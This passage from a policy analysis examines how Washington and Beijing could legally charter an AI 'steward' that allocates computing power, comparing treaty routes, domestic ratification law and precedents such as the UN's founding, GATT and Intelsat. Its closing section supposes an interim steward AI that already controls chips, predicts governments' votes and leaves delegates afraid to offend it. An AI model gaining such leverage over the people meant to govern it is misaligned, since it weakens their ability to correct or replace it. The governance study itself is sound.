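At its best, this route is by far the fastest. If talks opened in January 2027 and went at the pace of the Moscow negotiation, a charter would be in force by the end of March, well before the earliest dates forecast for superhuman AI. That assumes the two governments have already done the equivalent of five years' arguing. The Moscow treaty took four years and eleven months counted from the first test ban talks in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about four and a half years from the first American draft. At those speeds, a charter would be in force in December or July 2031 respectively, only a little earlier than through the UN Charter or a Rome-style conference. After six months of summits in 2026, the two countries have a dialogue, an undefined channel and an undefined minimum, none of which concerns a steward.

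A prior bargain is the least inclusive option. The United States and China would draft the text, and nobody else would vote on it. Other states would join only when asked to be bound, and their chance of changing anything would depend on how much the founders needed them. MacAskill's group is larger and consists mostly of democracies, but one country could outvote the rest on ordinary matters.

From the first day, the bargain would bind the two states that matter most and cover most of the world's AI computing power. Other states would have no obligations to the steward until they joined. The steward's authority over its two founders would last only as long as each preferred the arrangement to a race it thought it could win.

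## What Washington and Beijing must approve at home

The United States and China would each have to approve a charter under their own constitutions before it bound them. A UN Charter amendment, a standalone treaty and a binding bilateral agreement would all need approval from much the same bodies: the president and Congress in Washington, and the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, in Beijing. The charter would also have to take effect in each country's domestic law, because a company in Texas is bound by American law and not directly by an agreement between governments.

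### Three American instruments

"Treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law than in international law: an agreement the president makes under Article II of the Constitution with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that the United States makes most of its binding international agreements in other ways. By some estimates, more than 90 per cent are executive agreements, which don't go to the Senate for that vote.

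| Instrument | Who approves it | Example | Could it carry a charter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | UN Charter | Yes, with a statute to carry it out |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of both houses | North American Free Trade Agreement | Perhaps, at least for computing power |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | 1973 Vietnam peace agreement | No |

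A president can also make an executive agreement under a treaty that the Senate has already approved. Once a charter existed, this kind of agreement could cover the details of a steward, such as the rules for inspectors at a particular site.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 are present, 34 can defeat it. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and have less than 8 per cent of the country's people. The House of Representatives has no vote on a treaty, but a steward's supporters would still need its support, because Congress would have to pass a statute before the government could pay for the steward's data centres or prosecute a company that hid a training run. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, and have suggested that it cannot create crimes or raise taxes either.

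A congressional-executive agreement needs only that statute, so one law could both approve the charter and carry it out. The law needs simple majorities, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Scholars dispute whether this method can replace an Article II treaty. Mulligan cites Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, who consider it a complete alternative, and Laurence Tribe, who thinks significant agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. John Yoo argues that Congress may approve agreements on matters it already regulates, such as foreign commerce, but that arms control and military alliances require a treaty. On Yoo's view, the steward's power to allocate chips might pass as an ordinary law, while its power over weapons laboratories would need the votes of 67 senators.

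Practice has not followed Yoo's line consistently. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went to the Senate, while both houses of Congress passed legislation approving a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. Since then the Senate has repeatedly declared that it will accept militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. Courts have not settled the matter. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have been a treaty was a political question.

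The State Department's checklist for deciding whether an agreement should be a treaty includes whether the agreement brings risks for the whole nation, whether it will affect state laws, how long it will last and what Congress prefers. Almost every factor on the list would favor a treaty for a steward with lasting authority.

A president acting alone could not charter a steward. Courts have held that a sole executive agreement cannot override a conflicting statute on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress, and trade in chips is one of those matters. A 1961 law, as amended, also generally forbids the executive to accept militarily significant limits on American forces without a treaty or legislation. The president could still make a political commitment, like the AI understandings with Xi in 2026. Since September 2023, the law has required the government to report important written commitments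 of this kind to Congress, except those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A written bargain about military AI might therefore not have to be reported.

### Two treaties in the Senate

President Lyndon Johnson sent the Senate the two amendments enlarging the UN's councils on 6 April 1965. In his message, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), he called them realistic and fair to the new members from Africa and Asia. He also assured senators that the permanent members would keep their veto and that the UN was "not a world government" but an organisation of governments that took part by consent. The committee held two days of hearings and reported favourably on 5 May, according to the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1965). The Senate consented on 3 June.

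Other Senate votes on the UN Charter passed by similarly wide margins. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July 1945 (Voteview, *Key Vote 79th Congress > Senate > Vote 65*, 1945) and the second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council by 80 to 7 on 5 September 1973 (Voteview, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 366*, 1973). Senators evidently do not object to amending the Charter as such. But a president who asked them to accept a steward could not repeat Johnson's second reassurance, and could repeat the first only if the steward's orders were subject to an American veto.

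The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force without American ratification, shows what happens when a treaty limits something that senators regard as vital. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and that American warheads would stay reliable without further testing. By October 1999 supporters knew they were short of votes. USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) describes an attempt by leaders of both parties to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, which even some opponents favoured. The attempt collapsed on 13 October, and the Senate rejected the treaty that evening by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans voted in favour, and the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

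The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The General Assembly's overwhelming vote for the treaty three years earlier had not helped it in the Senate.

A steward would face both 1999 objections in a stronger form. Senators would ask how anyone could be sure that China had not hidden a data centre from the steward. They would also ask what the United States would do if it gave up control of its computing power and the arrangement then failed. The test ban, by contrast, would have required the country only to continue a halt in testing that it had observed since 1992.

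### When an order reaches an American company

Suppose the Senate has consented and the steward orders a laboratory in Ohio to close. Whether the laboratory must obey depends on American constitutional law, which three cases help explain.

American courts treat it as settled that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. Justice Hugo Black stated this principle in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), writing for four justices. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England. A military court convicted her under an agreement with Britain that let the United States try the families of its service members there. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a civilian jury trial, with two more justices agreeing with that result on narrower grounds.

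The owner of the Ohio laboratory would therefore keep the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and against losing property without due process or compensation. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it addressed the same problem by requiring inspectors to obtain a warrant if an owner refused them entry. It also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A steward could work with warrants, but a similar national security exception would let Washington keep it out of the laboratories that other governments worried about most.

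*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that even a binding international decision may have no force in an American court. Police in Texas had not told José Medellín, a Mexican whom the state later sentenced to death, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that American courts had to review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court ruled by six to three that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction was law that Texas had to follow. Each member of the UN "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments under the UN Charter, but the justices read this as a promise that governments would act later, and Congress had not yet turned that promise into law. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its international obligation.

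A steward's rulings would also lack domestic force in the United States, even if the steward were chartered through the UN, because the priority that Article 103 gives the UN Charter does not apply inside the country. Congress would have to pass a statute giving the rulings that force.

#### Methyl bromide

The third case concerns how far such a statute could go, and it is the closest parallel to the steward's duty to allocate chips. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005 but let its parties agree each year on exemptions for critical uses. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest would come from existing stocks. They also said that governments should take their existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency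 (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tons, although the country's stockpile seemed to be at least as large as its whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled for a federal appeals court that the treaty parties' decisions were not law that judges could enforce. If they were, he reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent, and either would raise serious constitutional problems. He gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany. If diplomats from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

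The court expressed doubts about delegation but did not forbid it. Randolph avoided the constitutional question by reading the parties' decisions as political commitments. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the ruling was narrow, because the treaty contained only an agreement to agree later and did not make the later decisions binding in American courts. A charter could be drafted differently, and Congress could expressly make the steward's allocations law, in which case the court would have to decide the constitutional question.

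If, for example, the steward allotted American companies 60 units of computing power for the year and the Commerce Department licensed 70, the reasoning of the methyl bromide case would prevent a rival company from suing to enforce the lower figure, and other governments could only protest. If a statute bound the department to the steward's figure, the rival could sue, but the department would first argue that the statute was unconstitutional.

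Congress has been cautious about this kind of automatic obligation. When it passed a law in 1998 to phase out methyl bromide, it tied the timetable to the Montreal Protocol as it stood on 21 October of that year, so a stricter timetable agreed later would not by itself have changed American law. If Congress implemented a charter in the same way, the rules it had read would become American law, but every new decision by the steward would need another vote in Congress.

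### How the United States could take it back

Congress can override a treaty at home by passing a later statute that conflicts with it, because American courts apply whichever is more recent. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia to resume, in defiance of mandatory Security Council sanctions. An appeals court acknowledged the conflict with the UN Charter but let the imports continue, and Congress did not fully restore the ban until 1977. If a later Congress told companies to ignore the steward, they could lawfully do so in America, though the United States would be in breach of the charter under international law.

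The president's power to leave a treaty is less certain. The Constitution does not mention withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how Congress and presidents mostly shared the decision in the nineteenth century, and presidents gradually took it over in the twentieth. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power.

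Both sides have since hardened their positions. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts, claimed that the power to withdraw from treaties belongs to the president alone and that Congress cannot restrict it. In 2023 Congress passed its first law forbidding a president to withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The law applies to the treaty that founded NATO, and nobody has tested it in court. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might now be more willing to decide such a case than in 1979, but whoever sued would still have to show a personal injury, which members of Congress have often failed to do.

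Presidents continue to withdraw from international agreements on their own authority. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced its exit from more than sixty international bodies and agreements, including the UN's 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the withdrawal to stand because Congress has not acted and courts avoid ruling on the subject. They also think a later president could probably rejoin on the strength of the Senate's original consent. Harold Koh, a former State Department lawyer, has proposed a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would need the same kind of approval as joining it, but courts have not adopted it.

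If this practice applied to a steward, one president could take American data centres out of the system and the next could put them back, without another Senate vote. Few other governments would hand over their own chips on those terms.

### Beijing

China's procedure has fewer stages at which a charter could publicly fail. The State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of around 170 members that usually meets every two months, decides by majority whether to ratify treaties and "important agreements", and the president then ratifies those it approves. The full Congress, with nearly 3,000 deputies, does not need to vote.

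China's 1990 law on treaty procedure lists the agreements that must go to the Standing Committee. They include political treaties, agreements about territory, agreements that conflict with Chinese laws, and any agreement whose parties have made it subject to ratification. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself. A charter would have to go to the Standing Committee because it would be political and would surely conflict with existing laws on data, security and the control of companies.

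The Standing Committee can act quickly. It approved the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after it was signed in Shanghai. In August 2000 it approved China's entry into the World Trade Organization more than a year before negotiators finished the terms, leaving the final step to the president. Beijing could therefore approve a charter in principle before a conference opened. The US Senate has no established way to do this.

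When China's leadership does not want to ratify a treaty, the treaty usually goes without a vote. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and its government sent the text to the legislature, which has never voted on it. China also signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has not ratified it. If Beijing delayed a steward's charter in the same way, foreign negotiators would have no recorded vote like the US Senate's 48 to 51 rejection of the test ban, and might not learn for years whether the delay meant refusal.

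#### Sovereignty and the Party

The Foreign Relations Law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, limits which treaties China can accept and how it can carry them out. Treaties must not contravene the Constitution (Article 30), and applying them must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests (Article 31). If the steward ordered a data centre in Inner Mongolia to shut down, officials could cite Article 31 as a reason to refuse. They would be following Chinese law, but China would still owe the other parties compliance, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to which it is a party, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

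The same law places foreign relations under the centralised leadership of the Communist Party and has a central Party body decide and coordinate policy. That body is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi heads. The chairman of the legislature normally sits with him on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group. The legislature's own Standing Committee would almost certainly vote on a charter only after these leaders had made a decision.

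Outsiders know much less about how China's leaders reach such decisions. The Party does not publish its debates, and nobody outside can reliably say which ministries or generals have the influence to stop a treaty. A steward would clearly threaten the Party more directly than most treaties do, because the Party's claim to lead everything leaves little room for an authority it cannot instruct or replace.

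### Would either constitution have to change?

Some countries' constitutions provide for transfers of authority. Article 24 of Germany's Basic Law lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by ordinary law. Neither the American nor the Chinese constitution has a comparable clause.

The argument that the United States would need a constitutional amendment starts from the Constitution's assignment of all federal legislative power to Congress, executive power to the president and judicial power to the courts. The steward's annual limits on training runs look like legislation, and its binding rulings on disputes look like the judgments of a court. The Constitution also prescribes how the country appoints officers who exercise significant authority under US law, and none of those methods fits a foreign-hosted machine with no fixed term.

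There are good arguments on the other side. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for delegating too much power to a federal agency since the 1930s. Congress has also let international bodies decide matters with domestic effect. Since 1989, panels of trade specialists from the United States and its neighbours have been able to review certain import duties in place of American courts, and American agencies must act on their rulings. Opponents have called this unconstitutional, but a court dismissed a challenge in the 1990s because the group that brought it had no standing to sue. Treaties can also cover matters that would normally belong to the states. The Supreme Court allowed this for migratory birds in 1920 and declined to overturn that ruling in 2014, though in the 2014 case it refused to apply the law implementing a chemical weapons treaty to a woman who had smeared toxic chemicals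 on a rival's mailbox.

Whether the United States would need a constitutional amendment probably depends on whether an American official could reject the steward's decisions. If the steward recommended an allocation and the Commerce Department could reject it, Congress could authorize the arrangement by statute. If the steward's order bound Americans directly and no one in Washington could lawfully refuse it, an amendment looks necessary. A lasting general authority over laboratories and computing power goes much further than a trade panel, which decides one case about one duty under a system Congress can end whenever it likes. The drafters would thus have to choose between a weak steward that Congress could create and a strong one that needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states.

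A campaign to charter the strong kind of steward might provoke a constitutional amendment against it. Senator John Bricker of Ohio led a push for an amendment to limit the domestic effect of treaties, and in February 1954 one version fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate.

The text of China's Constitution provides a strong case for an amendment. It vests state power in the people's congresses, and since 2018 its first article has called the Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. A steward that could overrule the congresses and the Party would contradict these provisions. The argument against an amendment is that China has accepted binding Security Council decisions and World Trade Organization rulings without changing its Constitution. Chinese courts also could not strike down the charter, because the Standing Committee of the National People's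 Congress interprets the Constitution. If the committee ratified the charter, its view that the charter was compatible with the Constitution would be final in practice.

A constitutional amendment would not be hard to obtain if China's leadership wanted one. It needs the votes of two-thirds of all deputies to the National People's Congress. Deputies approved the last set of amendments, which included abolishing presidential term limits, by 2,958 votes to 2 in March 2018. The Party's Central Committee had endorsed them about two months earlier.

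Skipping a required domestic approval could weaken the charter under international law. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention lets a state argue that its consent was invalid if it manifestly broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. If a president gave up control of American data centres without Congress's approval, a successor could make that argument.

### The approval that asks least

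| Route | Approval in Washington | Approval in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter amendment | Two-thirds of the Senate, then a statute | Standing Committee |
| Standalone treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, then a statute; or possibly one statute alone | Standing Committee |
| Great-power bargain that creates a steward | The same as for a standalone treaty | Standing Committee |
| Great-power bargain as a political commitment | The president | The Party leadership |

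A bargain between Washington and Beijing requires the least domestic approval, but only while it remains a political commitment. Once it gives a steward binding authority, it needs the same approvals as a treaty written by 150 states. Amending the UN Charter would be slightly harder in Washington, because the Senate approved the original and its amendments as Article II treaties and is very unlikely to let a president switch to a simple majority for a much bigger change. In Beijing, the approvals required for the three binding routes differ very little.

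A political commitment is the easiest agreement to approve and the easiest to undo, since a president can drop it in a speech. But a two-thirds vote in the Senate does not make an agreement correspondingly durable, as the climate convention shows. A congressional-executive agreement might last longer than a treaty, even though it needs fewer Senate votes. According to Mulligan, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 2018 that presidents may not be free to leave such an agreement if the statute approving it restricts withdrawal. In 2020, the Office denied that Congress could restrict withdrawal from a treaty. It might extend that reasoning to congressional-executive agreements, but a charter's supporters would have a better legal argument against withdrawal if the statute approving the charter restricted it.

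China already has something like Koh's rule. Its 1990 law requires it to leave a treaty by the same procedure it used to conclude it, so leaving a charter would take another decision by the Standing Committee. This is a weak obstacle when the same Party leaders control both decisions. They could reverse the first one within weeks. An American reversal might have to wait for an election, and everyone would know the date in advance.

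## Combining the routes in sequence

The three routes can be stages of one process. The United Nations began as a bargain among a few great powers, which put their draft to an open conference and then waited for a fixed list of states to ratify the result. The UN Charter entered into force fourteen months after the first joint talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went through similar stages more slowly. A steward's charter could follow the same path and end with an amendment to the UN Charter, so supporters would have to choose an order as well as a route.

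### How the United Nations began

American officials started planning a new world organisation in 1939 and worked on it seriously from 1942. One State Department committee met 45 times in nine months, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, written with future AI agreements in mind. By the end of 1943, the American draft contained most of today's UN: a small council in which four powers had a veto, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

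In October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared in Moscow that the world needed such an organisation. Their diplomats met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not negotiate alongside China, so the Americans and British met each of them in turn. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* notes one important gap in the published proposals, which did not set out the voting procedure in the Security Council.

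All four governments wanted a veto, but they disagreed about whether a great power could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) recounts how Gromyko rejected any limit on the veto in such disputes in September 1944 and Stalin rejected it again in December. By January Roosevelt also had doubts about the limit, because he could imagine a dispute with Mexico in which the United States would have no vote.

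Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945. According to *The Making of the United Nations*, their formula lets a permanent member involved in a dispute veto sanctions, but not a Security Council recommendation for settling the dispute peacefully. In a quarrel with Turkey, for example, the Soviet Union could have vetoed an embargo but not a recommendation of mediation.

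#### What fifty states could change

The sponsors sent the invitations on 5 March and disclosed the voting formula at the same time. Only states that had declared war on Germany and Japan were eligible, though the conference later admitted four more. Fifty states took part in San Francisco, from 25 April to 26 June. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, every part of the text needed a two-thirds majority.

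This gave the smaller states formal control, but in practice the four sponsors could veto other countries' amendments, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar. Herbert Evatt of Australia proposed requiring three vetoes to defeat a decision. He accepted a veto over military action, since the great powers would do the fighting, but not over attempts to settle a dispute by talking. Senator Connally replied that delegates could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also report that they had torn up the charter. He then ripped up a copy in front of them. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

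The opponents had also lost their strongest ally. France had signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat, and had presented itself as a champion of the smaller countries, but it changed its mind after the Americans courted it. Washington and Beijing could win over a critic of their charter the same way, for instance by offering India one of the keys that switch the steward off.

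On 22 May the smaller states submitted 23 questions about the veto, which exposed a disagreement among the sponsors. The Americans had assumed that a permanent member could not prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, answered that it could. Truman's envoy in Moscow, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter with Stalin, who dropped the demand on 6 June. Campaign groups got human rights and education into the text, and the conference also produced the review clause in Article 109. A conference that follows a great-power bargain can therefore add to the text and clear up ambiguities, but it will probably not remove what the sponsors came to protect.

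The precedent makes this sequence look more promising than it is. The sponsors were allies in a world war, and they held the conference before the war ended partly because they feared that governments would lose interest in peacetime. The United States and China are rivals, and neither has spent years drafting a charter for a steward. The months after an AI disaster might be the closest equivalent to wartime urgency.

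### Replacing the League

The League of Nations still existed in 1945, and Article 26 of its Covenant allowed amendments if every member of the League's Council and a majority of the members of its Assembly ratified them. The founders of the UN instead wrote a new treaty and left the Covenant in place. The United States had never joined the League, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, so two of the UN's four sponsors would have had no vote on an amendment.

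The League and the UN coexisted for almost six months, until the League's Assembly met in Geneva and dissolved the League on 18 April 1946. The *Resolution for the Dissolution of the League of Nations* (1947) gives practical reasons: the UN had similar purposes, it had begun work, and most League members already belonged to it. The legal basis was weak, because the Assembly relied on Article 3 of the Covenant, which only let it deal with any matter within the League's sphere of action. The text in the New Zealand archive Papers Past kept the League in existence only to wind up its affairs, under a Board of Liquidation. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) records that both organisations had approved a common plan for moving League assets to the UN.

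The League's court raised another legal problem, because some states that had accepted its statute did not belong to the League. New Zealand's delegation reported, in a document also held by Papers Past, that the facts of the situation and a general wish for a tidy liquidation outweighed the legal arguments.

A steward's charter could bypass the UN Charter's amendment procedure in the same way, but it could not easily replace the UN. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty ends when all its parties conclude a later treaty intended to replace it. All 193 UN members would therefore have to consent, so each would have the veto that only the five permanent members have now. The League's members could ignore such difficulties because hardly anyone wanted to object. Britain and France exchanged permanent seats on the League's Council for permanent seats on the Security Council. Russia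 would have to give up its veto, and a charter written by the United States and China might offer it nothing comparable.

The realistic way to bypass the UN is to found a separate organisation and leave the UN running. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, however, states' Charter obligations would prevail over the steward's orders. Article 20 of the League of Nations Covenant also gave the Covenant priority over members' other agreements, which did not save the League once the great powers had begun working outside it. But governments still use the UN, so they would have good reason to rely on Article 103 against an unwelcome order.

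### Starting before everyone has ratified

Each stage of a sequence takes time, and states have used two devices to start work while they wait. Provisional application puts a finished treaty into effect early. An interim agreement is a short treaty that runs until governments negotiate a fuller one.

#### Tariffs from 1948

In 1947, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva and signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Several needed a long time to bring it fully into force and did not want to delay the cuts. The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* reproduces the short protocol that allowed them to start sooner. Eight governments, including those of Britain, France and the United States, promised to apply the agreement from 1 January 1948, provided all eight signed by 15 November 1947. Any of them could stop applying it on sixty days' notice.

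The protocol also spared governments from changing their laws, because they had to apply the central trade rules only as far as "existing legislation" allowed. In 1949 a working party accepted that Brazil could keep a tax that discriminated against imports, because a 1945 law required it and officials had no power to change the rate. Where officials had discretion, they had to follow the agreement.

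A similar clause could let a steward begin work in the United States before Congress voted. American law already gives the executive wide discretion over chip exports, so officials could follow the steward's allocations when issuing export licences. But no existing law lets them require a company to get permission for a domestic training run.

The drafters expected a planned International Trade Organization to take over soon. Congress never approved that organisation's charter, and the provisional arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, 47 years after it began. In 1989, Norway was still defending its restrictions on imported apples and pears under the clause about existing laws. The panel that heard the case objected to stretching the 1947 clause beyond its original purpose.

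#### Satellites from 1964

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, started under an interim agreement, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). To take effect, the agreement needed only two governments to sign without requiring further approval at home, and it did so on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Eleven signatures had legal effect immediately, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). A government that still needed approval could apply the agreement provisionally, but its signature lapsed if it had neither approved nor applied the agreement within nine months.

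Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and held 61 per cent. Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent in total, reducing the existing members' shares proportionally, so this rule could not bring Comsat below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). Important decisions required the largest holder's share plus 12.5 percentage points, which was 73.5 per cent at the start. The other members together held only 39 per cent, so they could not pass an important decision without Comsat, and Comsat needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5 per cent. If the members could not agree within sixty days on which satellites to build for global coverage, the margin fell to 8.5 points, which made it harder for a minority to delay the work.

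Intelsat's members aimed to have a permanent treaty in force by 1 January 1970. The *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) opened in Washington in February 1969, but the treaty took effect only on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, the treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the shares. The United States could therefore have blocked it and kept the interim agreement, which had no expiry date. Instead, the United States accepted the new treaty, which capped any member's votes on the governing board at 40 per cent and phased out Comsat's role as manager.

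Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent for a steward that starts with a few states and becomes more inclusive. But the network reached global coverage in 1969, so the states that gained influence in 1973 joined a system that others had already designed. This mattered little for satellites, because engineers could replace them every few years, but the early choices for a steward would include its training and goals.

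### Connecting a separate body to the UN

An organisation outside the UN can join the UN's work through a relationship agreement, a contract with the UN about reports, information and attendance at meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had one since 14 November 1957, three and a half months after its statute took effect. The agency remains autonomous, reports every year to the General Assembly, and can bring breaches of its inspection rules to the Security Council. The International Criminal Court made a similar agreement in 2004, more than two years after it came into being.

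The General Assembly can approve such an agreement by resolution, so no permanent member has a veto and no legislature has to ratify it again. The agreement puts no duty on any state and does not give the other organisation's decisions priority under Article 103. Its practical value is access to the Security Council. The agency reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and that December the Council imposed sanctions that bound every UN member. A steward that found a hidden weapons laboratory in a non-party state could also report it, and governments would have to act if the Council told them to. The steward would get no such help against a permanent member or a state that a permanent member chose to protect.

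### A sequence for a steward

Suppose that American and Chinese officials open talks in January 2027 and every stage takes as long as its quickest good precedent.

The sequence begins with a bilateral deal. It settles who hosts the steward, how each side can switch it off and which tests it must pass, and leaves the rules on weapons and rivers for others to write. The deal is a political commitment with no legal force, so either government can withdraw. For comparison, the talks at Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta took just under six months from the start of the first to the end of the second.

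The two governments then invite every state to a conference. The conference itself creates no duty to obey the steward. Under the usual two-thirds rule, more than a third of the delegations voting could defeat the draft, and either of the two governments could still leave. The San Francisco conference, which drafted the UN Charter, opened ten weeks after Yalta and lasted two months.

The resulting treaty enters into force once the United States, China and sixty other states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that have ratified. Either the United States or China can therefore block it by not ratifying. Congress and China's Standing Committee have to vote during this stage. The UN Charter took four months from signing to entry into force, and the US Senate consented to it about a month after the signing.

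The new organisation next concludes a relationship agreement with the UN, and its members propose an amendment to the UN Charter. Once in force, the amendment binds every UN member and gives the steward's orders priority over other treaties. Russia, France or Britain could still veto the amendment under Article 108, but that would stop only the extension to non-parties, because the treaty would already be in force among its members. Adopting the treaty first therefore removes much of the bargaining power that the veto gives them.

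| Stage | Whom it binds | Who can still stop it | Precedent | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral deal | Nobody in law | Washington or Beijing | Dumbarton Oaks to Yalta, under 6 months | June 2027 |
| Open conference | Nobody yet | More than a third of those voting, or a leading state that leaves | San Francisco, 10 weeks' wait and 2 months' talks | November 2027 |
| Treaty with threshold | States that ratify | Washington or Beijing | UN Charter, 4 months | March 2028 |
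| Relationship agreement | The two organisations | A majority in the General Assembly, or the new body | IAEA, 3½ months | June 2028 |
| UN Charter amendment | All 193 UN members | Any permanent member, or 65 members that do not ratify | Enlargement of 1963, 623 days | November 2029 |

The last date optimistically assumes that the Assembly adopts the amendment on the day the treaty takes effect. Slower precedents give much later dates. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the steward's treaty would take effect in July 2031. If the amendment then took as long as the first enlargement of the UN's councils, counted from 1956, it would take effect in 2040. Even on the fast timetable, the treaty would take effect in March 2028, slightly too late if superhuman AI arrives before that year, as some forecasters think it may well do.

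### The universal mandate first

The same stages can run in the opposite order. The General Assembly would call a conference, all states would write the charter, and the leading states would then settle their remaining differences.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea followed roughly this sequence. In December 1970 the Assembly called a conference, which opened in 1973 and adopted a text in April 1982. Until then, no state had any duties under the text, and a hostile third of the delegations could have blocked it. The United States voted against it because of the rules on mining the deep seabed, but could not prevent other countries from ratifying it. The convention was due to take effect in November 1994, after sixty ratifications. Most industrial countries had still not joined, and without them the seabed authority would have had little money and few mining companies to regulate. So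 in July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules, largely to suit the critics. The United States signed it, but the Senate has never approved either text.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took almost 24 years to go from a General Assembly mandate to entry into force. At the same pace, a charter for a steward mandated in January 2027 would take effect at the end of 2050. The High Seas Treaty went through the same sequence in about eight years, but it did not require the strongest states to give up anything like their control of computing power.

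Starting with a conference of all states would let the smaller ones help write the first draft, which they could not do at San Francisco in 1945. More powerful states might still force changes later. The countries that spent nine years negotiating the seabed mining rules in the Law of the Sea Convention had to revise them to satisfy the states with the money and technology. A charter would be even more vulnerable to this pressure because the chips are concentrated in a few countries. Companies in the United States and China would also keep building AI while the conference negotiated.

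Intelsat suggests a useful way to combine the routes. In December 1961 the General Assembly resolved that satellite communications should be open to all countries without discrimination. The interim agreement that a small group wrote in 1964 cited this principle in its preamble and opened membership to every state in the International Telecommunication Union. An Assembly resolution could likewise set principles for a steward, such as every state's right to see the test results, before Washington and Beijing began to bargain. The resolution would not bind them, but other governments could judge the draft against it.

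### Could an interim steward become permanent?

An interim stage looks riskier when an AI runs it. Suppose the United States and China switch on a steward in June 2027, as soon as they have their deal, and promise that a conference will write its permanent charter. By the time delegates arrive, the steward is already allocating chips, knows which governments need more, and can probably predict how each will vote. The conference would be negotiating over an authority already in place, and some delegations would be afraid to offend the steward.

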